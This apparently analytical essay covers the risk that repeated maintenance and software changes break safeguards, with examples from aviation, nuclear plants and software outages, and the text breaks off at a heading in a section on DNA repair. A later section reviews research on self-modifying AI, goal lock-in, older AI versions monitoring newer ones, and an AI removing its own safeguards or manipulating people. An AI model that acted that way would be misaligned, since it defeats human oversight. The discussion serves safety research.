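US airlines must have someone other than the mechanic inspect any work that could endanger an aircraft if done badly. Only the inspection unit's own supervisors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector. This protects the inspector from a maintenance manager who needs the aircraft back in service.

Inspectors still miss many errors. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann assumed that a person checking someone else's routine work overlooks one error in ten with a written checklist and one in five without. Those figures are mostly expert judgement. In an experiment that Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories published in 2015, 82 inspectors examined precision parts for nuclear weapons. They missed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones. Looking for defects in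 a part is a different task from checking that a mechanic has reconnected a cable, but both sources suggest that an inspector who catches nine errors in ten is doing well.

The timing of an inspection can matter more than the inspector's skill. One of Eastern's mechanics said he could not feel whether a detector had seals once it was in the engine. An inspector who arrived at that point would probably have approved all three detectors, so the seals had to be checked before installation.

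A second inspector can also make the first person less careful. In an incident that Hobbs quotes, two workers sending off an aircraft each assumed the other had removed a pin that disables the nose-wheel steering, and the aircraft began to taxi with the pin still in.

Suppose a mechanic makes a mistake in 1% of jobs and an inspector catches 90% of those mistakes, leaving a fault in 0.1% of jobs. If the mechanic becomes less careful and makes twice as many mistakes, while the inspector trusts the mechanic and catches only 70%, faults remain in 0.6% of jobs. If the inspector catches only 50%, faults remain in 1% of jobs, the same as with a careful mechanic and no inspector. Managers can look for this loss of care by recording how many errors each check finds. They can also ask the inspector to measure something, such as a torque or a valve position, instead of confirming what the mechanic wrote.

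### Testing the whole function

Hobbs ranks designs that make an error impossible above functional checks, such as running an engine after work on it, and ranks functional checks above inspection by a second person. This ranking is a general judgement and is not based on measured detection rates. It also depends on people doing the checks, and in one survey of airline maintenance staff, more than 30% said they had skipped a required one in the past year.

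Tests can also miss important faults. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency grouped its 59 events by what was wrong with the testing, and put some events in more than one group.

| Weakness | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure for the test or the work was incomplete, unsuitable or out of date | 33 | Cleaning instructions told staff to put filters on pump inlets, but not to take them off |
| Nobody properly confirmed that the equipment worked afterwards | 18 | Staff reversed two electrical connections on a diesel generator and skipped the test that would have shown it |
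| The test did not cover every operating condition or part of the system | 16 | Wrong valve settings kept two pumps from reaching full flow for 14 years |
| People did the test wrongly, or with poor instructions or equipment | 9 | The wrong scaling factor for the safety valves |

The forgotten filters were found at three reactors on one site. The pumps passed their tests because the test water was clean, but in an emergency they might have had to draw untreated water, which would have clogged the filters. At another plant, staff replaced both level sensors on a tank without updating the calibration instructions. Draining the tank would have shown that the sensors were misreading the level, but staff tested them by simulating an emptying tank electronically, which could not reveal the error.

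A good test starts with the signal that would trigger the safeguard in an emergency and ends with the result the plant needs, such as full flow into the reactor. Some conditions are too dangerous or damaging to create in a working plant, so engineers have to test a sample part in a laboratory instead. At one plant, the method for testing backup batteries drained them so deeply that it shortened their lives.

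The agency concluded that none of the 59 events resulted from testing too seldom, although it called yearly testing too infrequent for one valve on its list. The analysts had also looked specifically for faults that normal tests missed. The events are therefore good evidence that tests need to cover more, but they can't show how often testing more frequently would have helped.

After Flight 855, Eastern began to supply the seals in a separate package attached to each detector, so that mechanics had to fit them. It also required mechanics to turn each engine for at least 30 seconds. Over the previous 20 months, eight detector incidents had forced crews to shut down an engine. At that rate, Eastern would have had about four more in the ten months before the NTSB finished its report. It had none, and the probability of that happening by chance was only about 2%. Mechanics were probably also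 more careful after such a well-known accident, so the new procedures may not explain all of the improvement.

### Waiting before the second job

A good test can miss faults that appear only after hours or weeks of use. Waiting before the second job helps reveal them only if the equipment runs in the meantime. If a standby pump sits idle for a month after its test, operators learn almost nothing new about it. They can learn more by running it for several hours, or by using it in place of the normal pump for a while.

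The ETOPS rules include a short wait of this kind. An airline may do the in-flight test on a passenger flight if the crew completes it by the time the aircraft reaches the point where extended operations begin. The wing engines on Flight 855 lost about 15 quarts of oil in roughly 35 minutes, so checking the gauges half an hour into a long flight would probably have revealed the leak while an airport was still close.

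### Staged rollout and rollback for software

Software engineers can install a change on thousands of machines within minutes, so any error in it reaches all of them. In a staged rollout, they install it on a small group first and widen the group only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike did not use a staged rollout for its faulty file.

The first group of machines to receive an update has to be large and varied enough to reveal a fault. If an update crashes one machine in a thousand, a group of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one that crashes, while a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Even a large and varied group will miss a fault that depends on a future date or an input that nobody has sent yet. Machines that back each other up should be in different groups.

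An automatic stop halts the rollout if the updated machines do worse than the others. Engineers have to choose carefully which signals trigger the stop. A crashed computer may send no error report, so the system should treat silence as a failure. A security filter that lets everything through may also produce no errors, so engineers should send it harmless imitation attacks and check that it still blocks them.

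If a change fails, engineers can roll the machines back to the old version, but only if they can still reach them. On 4 October 2021, a command during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. A program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so. The outage also disabled the company's internal tools and its separate emergency network, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook was offline for about six hours.

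A safer method is to keep the old version on each machine. The machine then returns to it automatically unless the new version confirms within a few minutes that it works and that engineers can still reach the machine. Some network routers offer this for configuration changes. The fallback needs its own test, ideally with the network disconnected.

Reverting to the old code does not always return a system to its earlier state. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital was running new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician had missed the eighth. New orders set off an obsolete program on that server, which flooded the market with unintended trades. Staff then removed the new code from the seven updated servers, and the same orders set off the obsolete program there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Engineers planning a rollback also have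 to account for data that the new version has already changed and security flaws that the old version would reopen.

Installing a security patch in stages leaves some machines exposed for longer. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and 1% of patches crash every machine that installs them. Installing a patch everywhere at once causes 100 crashes on average. If the company patches 100 machines, waits a day, extends the patch to 1,000, waits another day and then patches the rest, the average falls to one crash, assuming the first group always reveals the fault. But if attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched machines a day, about 19 break-ins occur during the two waits. Staging is then worthwhile only if a break-in does less than about five times as much harm as a crash.

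With waits of one hour instead of one day, the company would expect fewer than one extra break-in, and staging would be worthwhile unless a break-in cost more than about 125 times as much as a crash. An hour is enough to catch an update that crashes machines immediately, but not one that fills their memory over a week. To guard against that kind of fault, the company would have to keep some backup machines on the old version for longer and protect them from attack another way, such as by disconnecting them from the internet until they are needed.

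## Deciding whether a changed safeguard is as safe as the old one

Suppose a safeguard has worked for twenty years without a failure, and engineers then replace its software. Tests afterwards can show that the new software runs, but they will probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 demands. The twenty-year record doesn't show that the new software is safe either, because it was collected with the old software. Standard statistical methods assume that the chance of failure will stay the same as it was when the evidence was collected. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that assessors therefore treat any change to a system or its surroundings as cancelling the earlier evidence.

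Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. A one-line mistake can turn a filter that misses one attack in a million into one that misses them all. They thought engineers could gain confidence in a fix only by running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

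### The rule of three

If a safeguard fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below about 3/n, but not that it is any lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it when a trial finds no case of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A standby pump that passes every monthly test for thirty years has 360 successes, which show only that it fails less than about once in 120 attempts.

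For rare disasters, the rule requires a lot of evidence. Engineers would need about three million comparable changes without a loss to show that fewer than one change in a million is fatal, which would take 820 years at ten changes a day. They would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure, such as 1,000 identical safeguards running for thirty years, to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 years. If one failure occurred in that time, they would need about 47,000 system-years.

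The trials also have to be independent. If a company installs one patch on three million computers and none of them crashes, it has strong evidence about that patch but has still made only one change. The next patch could contain a new error.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Regulators require some aircraft equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether a system is about this reliable. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours.

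| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even that would give only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate. By the rule of three, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it with evidence. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees software run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running equally long again without failing. After ten years without failure, for example, it has a 10% chance of running another ninety without failing.

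Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but total testing time rose almost twelvefold. As at IBM, the most troublesome bugs turned up first, so later fixes improved reliability less.

Engineers could instead ask three teams to write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in three billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that two versions could actually fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs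 and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Where more evidence can come from

A fleet of 10,000 copies of a safeguard collects 30,000 system-years of evidence in only three years. But if the owner updates the software every month, each version runs for only about 830 system-years, which is enough to show that it fails less than once in about 280 years. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* raises the same concern about self-driving cars, since any software update can make past miles a worse guide to future ones.

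Simulation works better for many safeguards than for flight controls, because a safeguard may face only a few demands in its lifetime. If each simulated demand takes one minute, testers can run 30,000 in three weeks. If the safeguard handles them all, its chance of failing on any one demand is probably below 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Testing that claim at the same speed would take 5,700 years. Faster computers would help, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that the main doubt would then be whether the test equipment is reliable and can recognise a wrong response.

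Experience with earlier projects helps less than one might expect. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and we had no prior knowledge of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

Simple designs are more promising. A reactor's protection software may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a huge network of interacting programs. Engineers can also pair a complicated safeguard with one so simple that it may have no design faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how to assess such a pair, and *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that their formula needs only arithmetic. If the complicated safeguard fails on one demand in 10,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance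 of containing any fault, both fail on at most one demand in a million.

This design also helps with maintenance, because engineers can update the complicated safeguard and leave the simple one alone. Even if the update disables the complicated one, there is still a 99% chance that the simple one has no design fault. But the simple one's parts can still break, and the update must not affect anything the two share.

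### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers usually have some reason to think a replacement is an improvement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how much confidence in the old system then carries over to the new one. In their model, both systems do the same job in the same environment, and each has an unknown chance of failing on demand. The tests of the new system are independent and resemble real demands.

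The assessor of the new system has to state only two beliefs. In the main example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would also require a probability for every possible combination of the two systems' chances of failure, which nobody could justify. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every set of probabilities that fits the two stated beliefs, and report the worst result. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

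Before any tests, the assessor sees a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old one and a 1% chance that the old one was worse than believed, which add up to 11%. In the worst case, the new system fails on every demand if either is true, and on one in 1,000 demands otherwise. Its expected chance of failing on a demand is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.001 ≈ 0.111, or about 1 in 9.

One successful test rules out a system that always fails. After ten successes, the worst remaining possibility is that the system fails on about one demand in ten if either doubt is justified. Such a system is dangerous but could easily pass ten tests by luck. The expected chance of failure drops to 1 in 195.

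The table shows how this changes with more testing. The row for 100 tests is calculated from the same formula. The last column gives an ordinary estimate, rather than a worst case, for an assessor who knows nothing about either system and considers every probability of failure equally likely.

| Tests passed | Worst case if 90% sure the new system is no worse | Worst case if certain | Starting from ignorance |
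|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 102 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,002 |

Confidence in the old system is therefore most valuable when the new one has had little testing. After 1,000 tests, that confidence makes almost no difference, and further testing no longer improves the worst case. The assessor has claimed only that the old system is better than 1 in 1,000 and that the new one is no worse, so both could be exactly at that limit.

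To get below the limit, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 successful tests bring the worst case down to about 1 in 27,000.

The 90% is the weakest input. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and knew of nobody who had quantified this belief in practice. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers improve a program more often than they harm it. With 50% instead of 90%, the worst case after 1,000 successful tests is still about 1 in 780. A rough guess is good enough for a system that has passed that many tests, but not for one that has passed only ten.

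Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better than the old one will be too optimistic if they start with their beliefs about the old system and update them with the new test results. In one example, the expected failure chance starts at about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 successful tests, this method gives about 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million. The new system may be only slightly better than a bad old one. It would then pass more tests than the old one would have, so testing would take longer to expose it.

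### How far a long clean record carries over

Later versions of the model count the old system's successful demands directly, but in one of them, after about 500 million successes, further success by the old system reduced confidence in the new one. The assessor had said only that the new system was probably no worse than the old one, without saying whether this still held if the old one was exceptionally good. In the worst case, the new system failed to match the old one precisely when the old one was exceptionally good.

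Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues showed that this effect disappears if the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one does not depend on how good the old one was. That assumption is reasonable when engineers only add protection, such as a second monitor that can also shut down the plant, but harder to defend when they rewrite the whole program.

Even then, if engineers are 95% sure that a change did no harm, a clean record from before the change, however long, cannot justify more than 95% confidence in the new system. Suppose they need 99% confidence that the new system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and already have some reason to believe that both versions fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000. By the formula, they then need about 1,800 successful demands on the new system. Without any earlier evidence, they would need about 4,600.

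The benefit of past evidence can be smaller when the surroundings change and the system does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In the paper's calculation, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 driving situations handled safely in winter replace only about 120 in summer.

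Engineers can also build the new record gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of a rollout to the confidence gained so far.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Engineers can sometimes prove that a change to a program did no harm. They write a specification, which states in mathematical terms what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers even an input that might occur once in a billion years. Engineers may also be able to prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one except where they meant to change it. The old version's record would then still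 apply to the unchanged behavior.

A proof leaves several questions open:

- **Is the specification right?** In November 2025, Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when a file listed too many features. If the specification had told the software to stop in that situation, a proof would have confirmed that it did, and websites would still have gone down.
- **Do the surroundings match the assumptions?** A proof that Ariane 5's guidance software worked at Ariane 4's speeds could have been perfectly valid, and the rocket would still have broken up.
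- **Does the hardware work?** A proof about a program normally assumes that the memory keeps what the program stores there. On Voyager 1, a chip failed to do so.

The proof checker could also contain a bug, and so could the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, but not to remove the possible mismatch with reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say whether a proof justifies 99% or 99.99% confidence.

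The other obstacle to proof has been the work it takes. The proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. One later change affected less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

AI is making proofs much less work to write. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the steps. Most of these programs were far smaller than seL4, but models have improved considerably since then. If a model can redo a proof in hours, engineers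 can produce a new one after every change.

They do not have to trust the model's reasoning, because the checker verifies it. But somebody still has to read the specification and the assumptions after each change, because a model can make a proof easier by weakening either.

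## Adding up the risk of thousands of changes over millennia

People can rebuild a power station or a company after its safeguards fail, but some losses are permanent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. He calls the goal existential security, a state in which this risk "is low and stays low".

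Even a small risk adds up if it stays constant for many centuries. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, reproduces Ord's example of a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord therefore wants a "risk budget" for humanity's whole future, which each generation uses as slowly as it can. Aird adds that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

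Suppose a civilisation relies for thousands of years on one safeguard, such as a system that detects engineered pandemics. Its hardware will wear out every few decades and the threats will change, so people will have to repair and update it thousands of times, and each change could break it.

### The chance of surviving N changes

If each change has a chance q of ending in an unrecoverable loss, and the changes are independent, the chance of surviving N of them is (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−qN) when q is small.

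| Fatal-change chance, q | Survive 100 changes | Survive 10,000 changes | Survive a million changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

Ten thousand changes could mean one a year for 10,000 years or one a day for about 27 years. To keep the total risk of failure across all of them below 1%, q, the chance that any one change makes the safeguard fail, must be no more than about one in a million.

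People make errors far more often than that. If 7% of software fixes introduce a new defect, as Capers Jones estimated, the error rate is 70,000 times too high. US helicopters have roughly one maintenance accident for every 1,500 intervals between inspections, which is nearly 700 times too high. These errors rarely destroy everything an organisation is trying to protect, but the gap is so large that careful work alone is unlikely to close it.

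Experience could make each change less risky, as in Ord's example of a falling risk. Suppose the first change has a one-in-1,000 chance of being fatal, and the risk then falls in inverse proportion to the number of changes made, so that the hundredth carries a risk of one in 100,000. The total risk is about 1% after 10,000 changes and only 1.4% after a million. But this requires people to keep learning at the same pace for millennia, and organisations lose knowledge whenever experienced staff leave.

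### Finding errors before a demand comes

A latent fault is fatal only if a demand comes before anyone finds it. If D is the average time a fault stays hidden, then:

q ≈ ε × d × D

Suppose one change in 10,000 leaves a latent fault (ε = 0.0001), demands come once a century, and staff find each fault after about five weeks, or a tenth of a year. The chance of a demand during those five weeks is one in 1,000, so q is about one in ten million. The total risk over 10,000 changes is about 0.1%. If nobody could find the faults, each would stay until the next demand, so q would equal ε and the chance of surviving all 10,000 changes would be 37%.

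Finding and fixing errors is therefore more valuable than making very few of them. A team that made ten times as many errors but still found them within five weeks would keep the total risk to about 1%. A team that made a tenth as many errors but never found them would face a total risk of nearly 10%.

The same compounding applies to faults from natural decay. If staff make one change a year, the 10,000 years will include about 100 demands, and the safeguard has to work every time. The standby pump in the first section is unavailable 0.9% of the time, so it would have a 40% chance of working on all 100 demands. Two such pumps with independent faults would have a 99% chance. If a shared valve error also disabled both pumps 0.1% of the time, that chance would drop to 90%.

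### What could make the real risk higher

The 0.1% total depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Total risk over 10,000 changes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One latent fault in 100 escapes every test and stays until a demand | 1.1% |
| One change in 100 itself brings on a demand | 1.1% |
| One change in a million causes the catastrophe directly | 1.1% |
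| An attacker finds and uses every latent fault within five weeks | 63% |

The first problem in the table seems hard to avoid. Ten of the 37 modification faults that the Nuclear Energy Agency could date took more than two years to find. If one latent fault in ten escaped every test, the total risk in the example would be nearly 10%.

Changes can also coincide with demands, the times when a safeguard is needed. At Three Mile Island, maintenance probably set off the demand. Software engineers often change a filter because a new attack has appeared, which is when they most need it to work. Better tests after a change cannot help if the catastrophe happens during the change.

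The last row is much worse because demands no longer arrive at random. A safeguard against earthquakes might go a century without a demand, but an attacker can wait for a bad update and strike before the next test.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Common-cause failures raise the risk, but if fatal changes come in clusters, survival is more likely than the formula suggests. Suppose the 10,000 changes fall into 100 equal groups, and within each group either every change would be fatal or none would. If q is one in 10,000, the chance of survival is 99% instead of 37%, because the first change in a bad group is already fatal and the other 99 add no risk.

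### When nobody knows q

Suppose engineers calculate that q, the chance that any one change makes the safeguard fail, is one in ten million, but there is a 10% chance that they have overlooked something and q is really one in 1,000. Over 10,000 changes, the safeguard will almost certainly survive if they are right and almost certainly fail if they are wrong, so its overall chance of survival is about 90%. Reducing q further in the case where they are right would barely raise that figure.

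Planners who use the average value of q in the formula will underestimate the chance of survival. The average here is about one in 10,000, which would imply a 37% chance. Using the average works for a few changes, when the total risk is roughly proportional to q, but over thousands of changes that proportionality fails because even the high value of q cannot push the total risk above 100%.

To keep the total risk below 1%, the engineers must therefore be more than 99% sure that q isn't as high as one in 1,000. They can't safely learn this from experience. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 changes without a loss to be even 95% confident of that, and if q were one in 1,000, they would have only a 5% chance of surviving that many.

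The parts of the calculation that involve recovery are safer to measure. Engineers can count the latent faults they find, record how long each one lasted, and plant harmless faults to see whether the tests reveal them. If staff find all 300 planted faults, fewer than about 1% of such faults escape. Planting faults is useful only if they resemble real ones, and engineers can't plant a type of fault that nobody has thought of.

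### Restoring the original or copying the last version

Engineers who repair a safeguard need to compare it with either a fixed reference, such as the original program or a statement of what the safeguard must do, or the most recent version. If they copy each version from the last, errors accumulate. Similarly, a lineage of living things can die out if its genome gains too many errors per copy.

Suppose one copy in 100 introduces an error that nobody corrects. After 10,000 copies, each made from the one before, the program will contain about 100 errors. If engineers make every copy from the original, the latest copy has only a 1% chance of containing an error.

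Small biases add up too. If each technician sets an alarm threshold 0.01% higher than the last, nobody will notice, but after 10,000 changes the threshold will be 2.7 times its original value.

A safeguard's purpose can drift in the same way. If engineers accept each new version of a filter that blocks at least 99% as many attacks as the previous version, then after 100 updates the filter could be blocking only 37% as many attacks as the original. If they had compared each version with a fixed standard instead, they would have rejected the second or third.

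Attackers change their methods, so engineers can't keep reinstalling the original filter. A better reference is a description of what the filter must achieve and a set of test attacks that engineers add to but rarely remove from. They can then replace the code as often as they like.

The reference can also be wrong or change. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed. Metrologists then redefined the kilogram using a constant of nature. No such constant defines a safeguard's purpose, so people will occasionally have to amend the reference. They should do this much less often than they update the code, and with more people checking, because an error in the reference will spread to every later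 version.

### Whether error correction can preserve a goal

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that an institution could preserve its goals for millions of years or more. They consider a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. The institution could store a detailed description of its goals digitally, use error correction to repair damaged data, and keep copies in many places. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would be likely to interrupt it. They are claiming that this is possible, and the preserved goals could be terrible.

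The argument about storage is convincing. Suppose an archive contains a billion bits, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly checks. With three copies and a majority vote on every bit, an error would get through about once in 300 years. With seven copies, the chance of any wrong bit in a million years is about one in 30 million. These estimates assume that the copies fail independently and that someone keeps replacing the hardware, but an institution could add more copies if it had doubts.

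One objection is that error correction protects data only from accidental damage. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, reached millions of computers intact. If an institution approves a bad change to its goals, error correction will preserve that change.

An institution also has to apply its goals. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file and always followed them in the same way, protecting the file would be enough. But a system's goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned, so new knowledge could change how it behaves even if nobody edits them. Finnveden and colleagues consider limiting what such systems are allowed to think about. In the extreme case, the institution would block any reasoning that might change its values and give up progress in philosophy. It might then be unable to correct a moral mistake or deal with a threat its founders never imagined.

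Their conclusion's exceptions for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent attackers are also a serious limitation for a safeguard, because these may be the threats it is supposed to stop.

### Whether each change needs a proof

The risk of repeated changes motivated a 2013 draft paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on AI systems that rewrite themselves. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the paper, Yudkowsky argued that the total risk of catastrophe "should not have a significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". This means that if every earlier change went well, the next one should not add a significant new risk. Otherwise the risks compound, and a system that makes a billion changes would need the risk from each change to be about one in 100 billion to keep the total below 1%.

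Yudkowsky thought ordinary testing, which measures average performance on sample problems, was unsuitable for changes that could alter how a system represents or interprets its goals. A mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false and the proofs are otherwise sound, the total risk is about 1% whether the system makes ten changes or a billion. He thought proof might suit some early changes because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment, but he did not expect it to provide absolute safety.

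Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that "tile", meaning that they approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals. Their simplest version runs into a problem:

1. An agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will serve its goal.
2. The successor acts only when it has proved that an action serves the goal.
3. To trust the successor without checking every action in advance, the agent needs a general rule that whatever the successor proves is true.
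4. If the two reason from the same axioms, the agent needs this rule for its own proofs as well. Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, shows that a consistent system can establish the rule only for statements it can already prove.

The agent can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but then each generation would be weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Demski has since sketched basic results in *Understanding Trust* for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the action with the best average outcome. He stresses that an AI system must also have no motive to remove its safeguards later, whether by rewriting itself or manipulating people.

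Some readers doubted that this research was relevant to real AI systems. One commenter asked why the paper's model was more useful than modeling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky agreed that the model was very far from a realistic AI, but argued that a simple, precisely stated problem helps researchers see what they still can't do.

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues more directly that such a low error rate isn't needed. He thinks the number of changes that matter is closer to "tens" than to billions. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system almost 14 times as capable of designing AI, by which point its earlier work is obsolete. With ten changes, a q of one in 1,000 keeps the total risk at about 1%. Improvements of 30% may be unusually large, but even at 3% each, the same progress would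 take only about 89 changes.

Christiano also suggests releasing changes in batches. He estimates that waiting for a package worth 30% would slow progress by less than a quarter. Engineers would have fewer releases to test, so they could test each one more thoroughly. Batching doesn't remove the errors inside each package. However, he expects related changes to fail together, which would make survival more likely than the probability calculated with the formula for independent changes.

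His strongest argument is that a system could recover from errors, because older versions could watch newer ones and check that they work as intended. An error would then be dangerous mainly if the new version hid it, and he thinks few bugs would subtly change a program's goals while leaving it working almost perfectly. In terms of the earlier example, he expects very few faults to escape every test. That may be right for accidental bugs, but if even one fault in 100 escaped, the total risk would be eleven times as high.

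Christiano would also leave much of the problem to AI, since a system that reasons as well as people do could judge the reliability of its successors equally well. But a system could become good at improving itself before it became good at judging the risks. His count of "tens" also covers only the period before more capable systems take over the work. A safeguard that has to last 10,000 years will still need changes after that, and each new system will have to get them right.

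An AI system might decide to make fewer changes. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a system able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have the same reasons as humans to fear a more capable AI. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that doesn't recognise the danger or has already learned how to keep its successors' goals aligned with its own.

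Leaving a safeguard untouched is also dangerous. Suppose an untouched safeguard develops a disabling fault once in 100 years on average, and is needed equally often. If nobody tests or repairs it for a century, there is a 26% chance that it fails and is then needed, with fatal results. That century of neglect is riskier than 10,000 changes that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of being fatal.

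## What DNA repair shows about systems that repair themselves

Living things have copied DNA for more than three billion years, even though it is constantly damaged and repairs can add errors. DNA is a molecule with two long strands, each a sequence made up of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. An A on one strand normally faces a T on the other, and a C faces a G, so a cell can reconstruct either strand from its partner. A cell's complete DNA is its genome, and a lasting change to the sequence is a mutation.

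Sunlight, radiation and by-products of the cell's own chemistry alter the letters of DNA or break its strands. The cell also makes errors when it copies its whole genome before dividing. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and in animals some lead to cancer.

### Three layers of error correction

Proteins called polymerases copy DNA by matching new letters to an old strand. According to *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, they add a wrong letter about once every 100,000 letters. A human cell has to copy about 12.8 billion letters, but two further layers of correction remove nearly all the errors.

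| Layer | How it works | Errors left per copying |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of letters | The polymerase accepts letters that fit the old strand | about 128,000 |
| Proofreading | The polymerase cuts out a badly fitting letter it has just added | about 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | Other proteins later find and replace letters that do not pair | about 1 |

Mismatch repair works only if the cell can tell which of the two letters is wrong. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical marks that the new one lacks for a short time after copying. The cell uses the old strand as the reference, much as engineers can restore a program from an unchanged original. If repair comes too late, the next round of copying gives the wrong letter a matching partner, and comparing the strands can no longer reveal the error.

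### Repair with and without an intact copy

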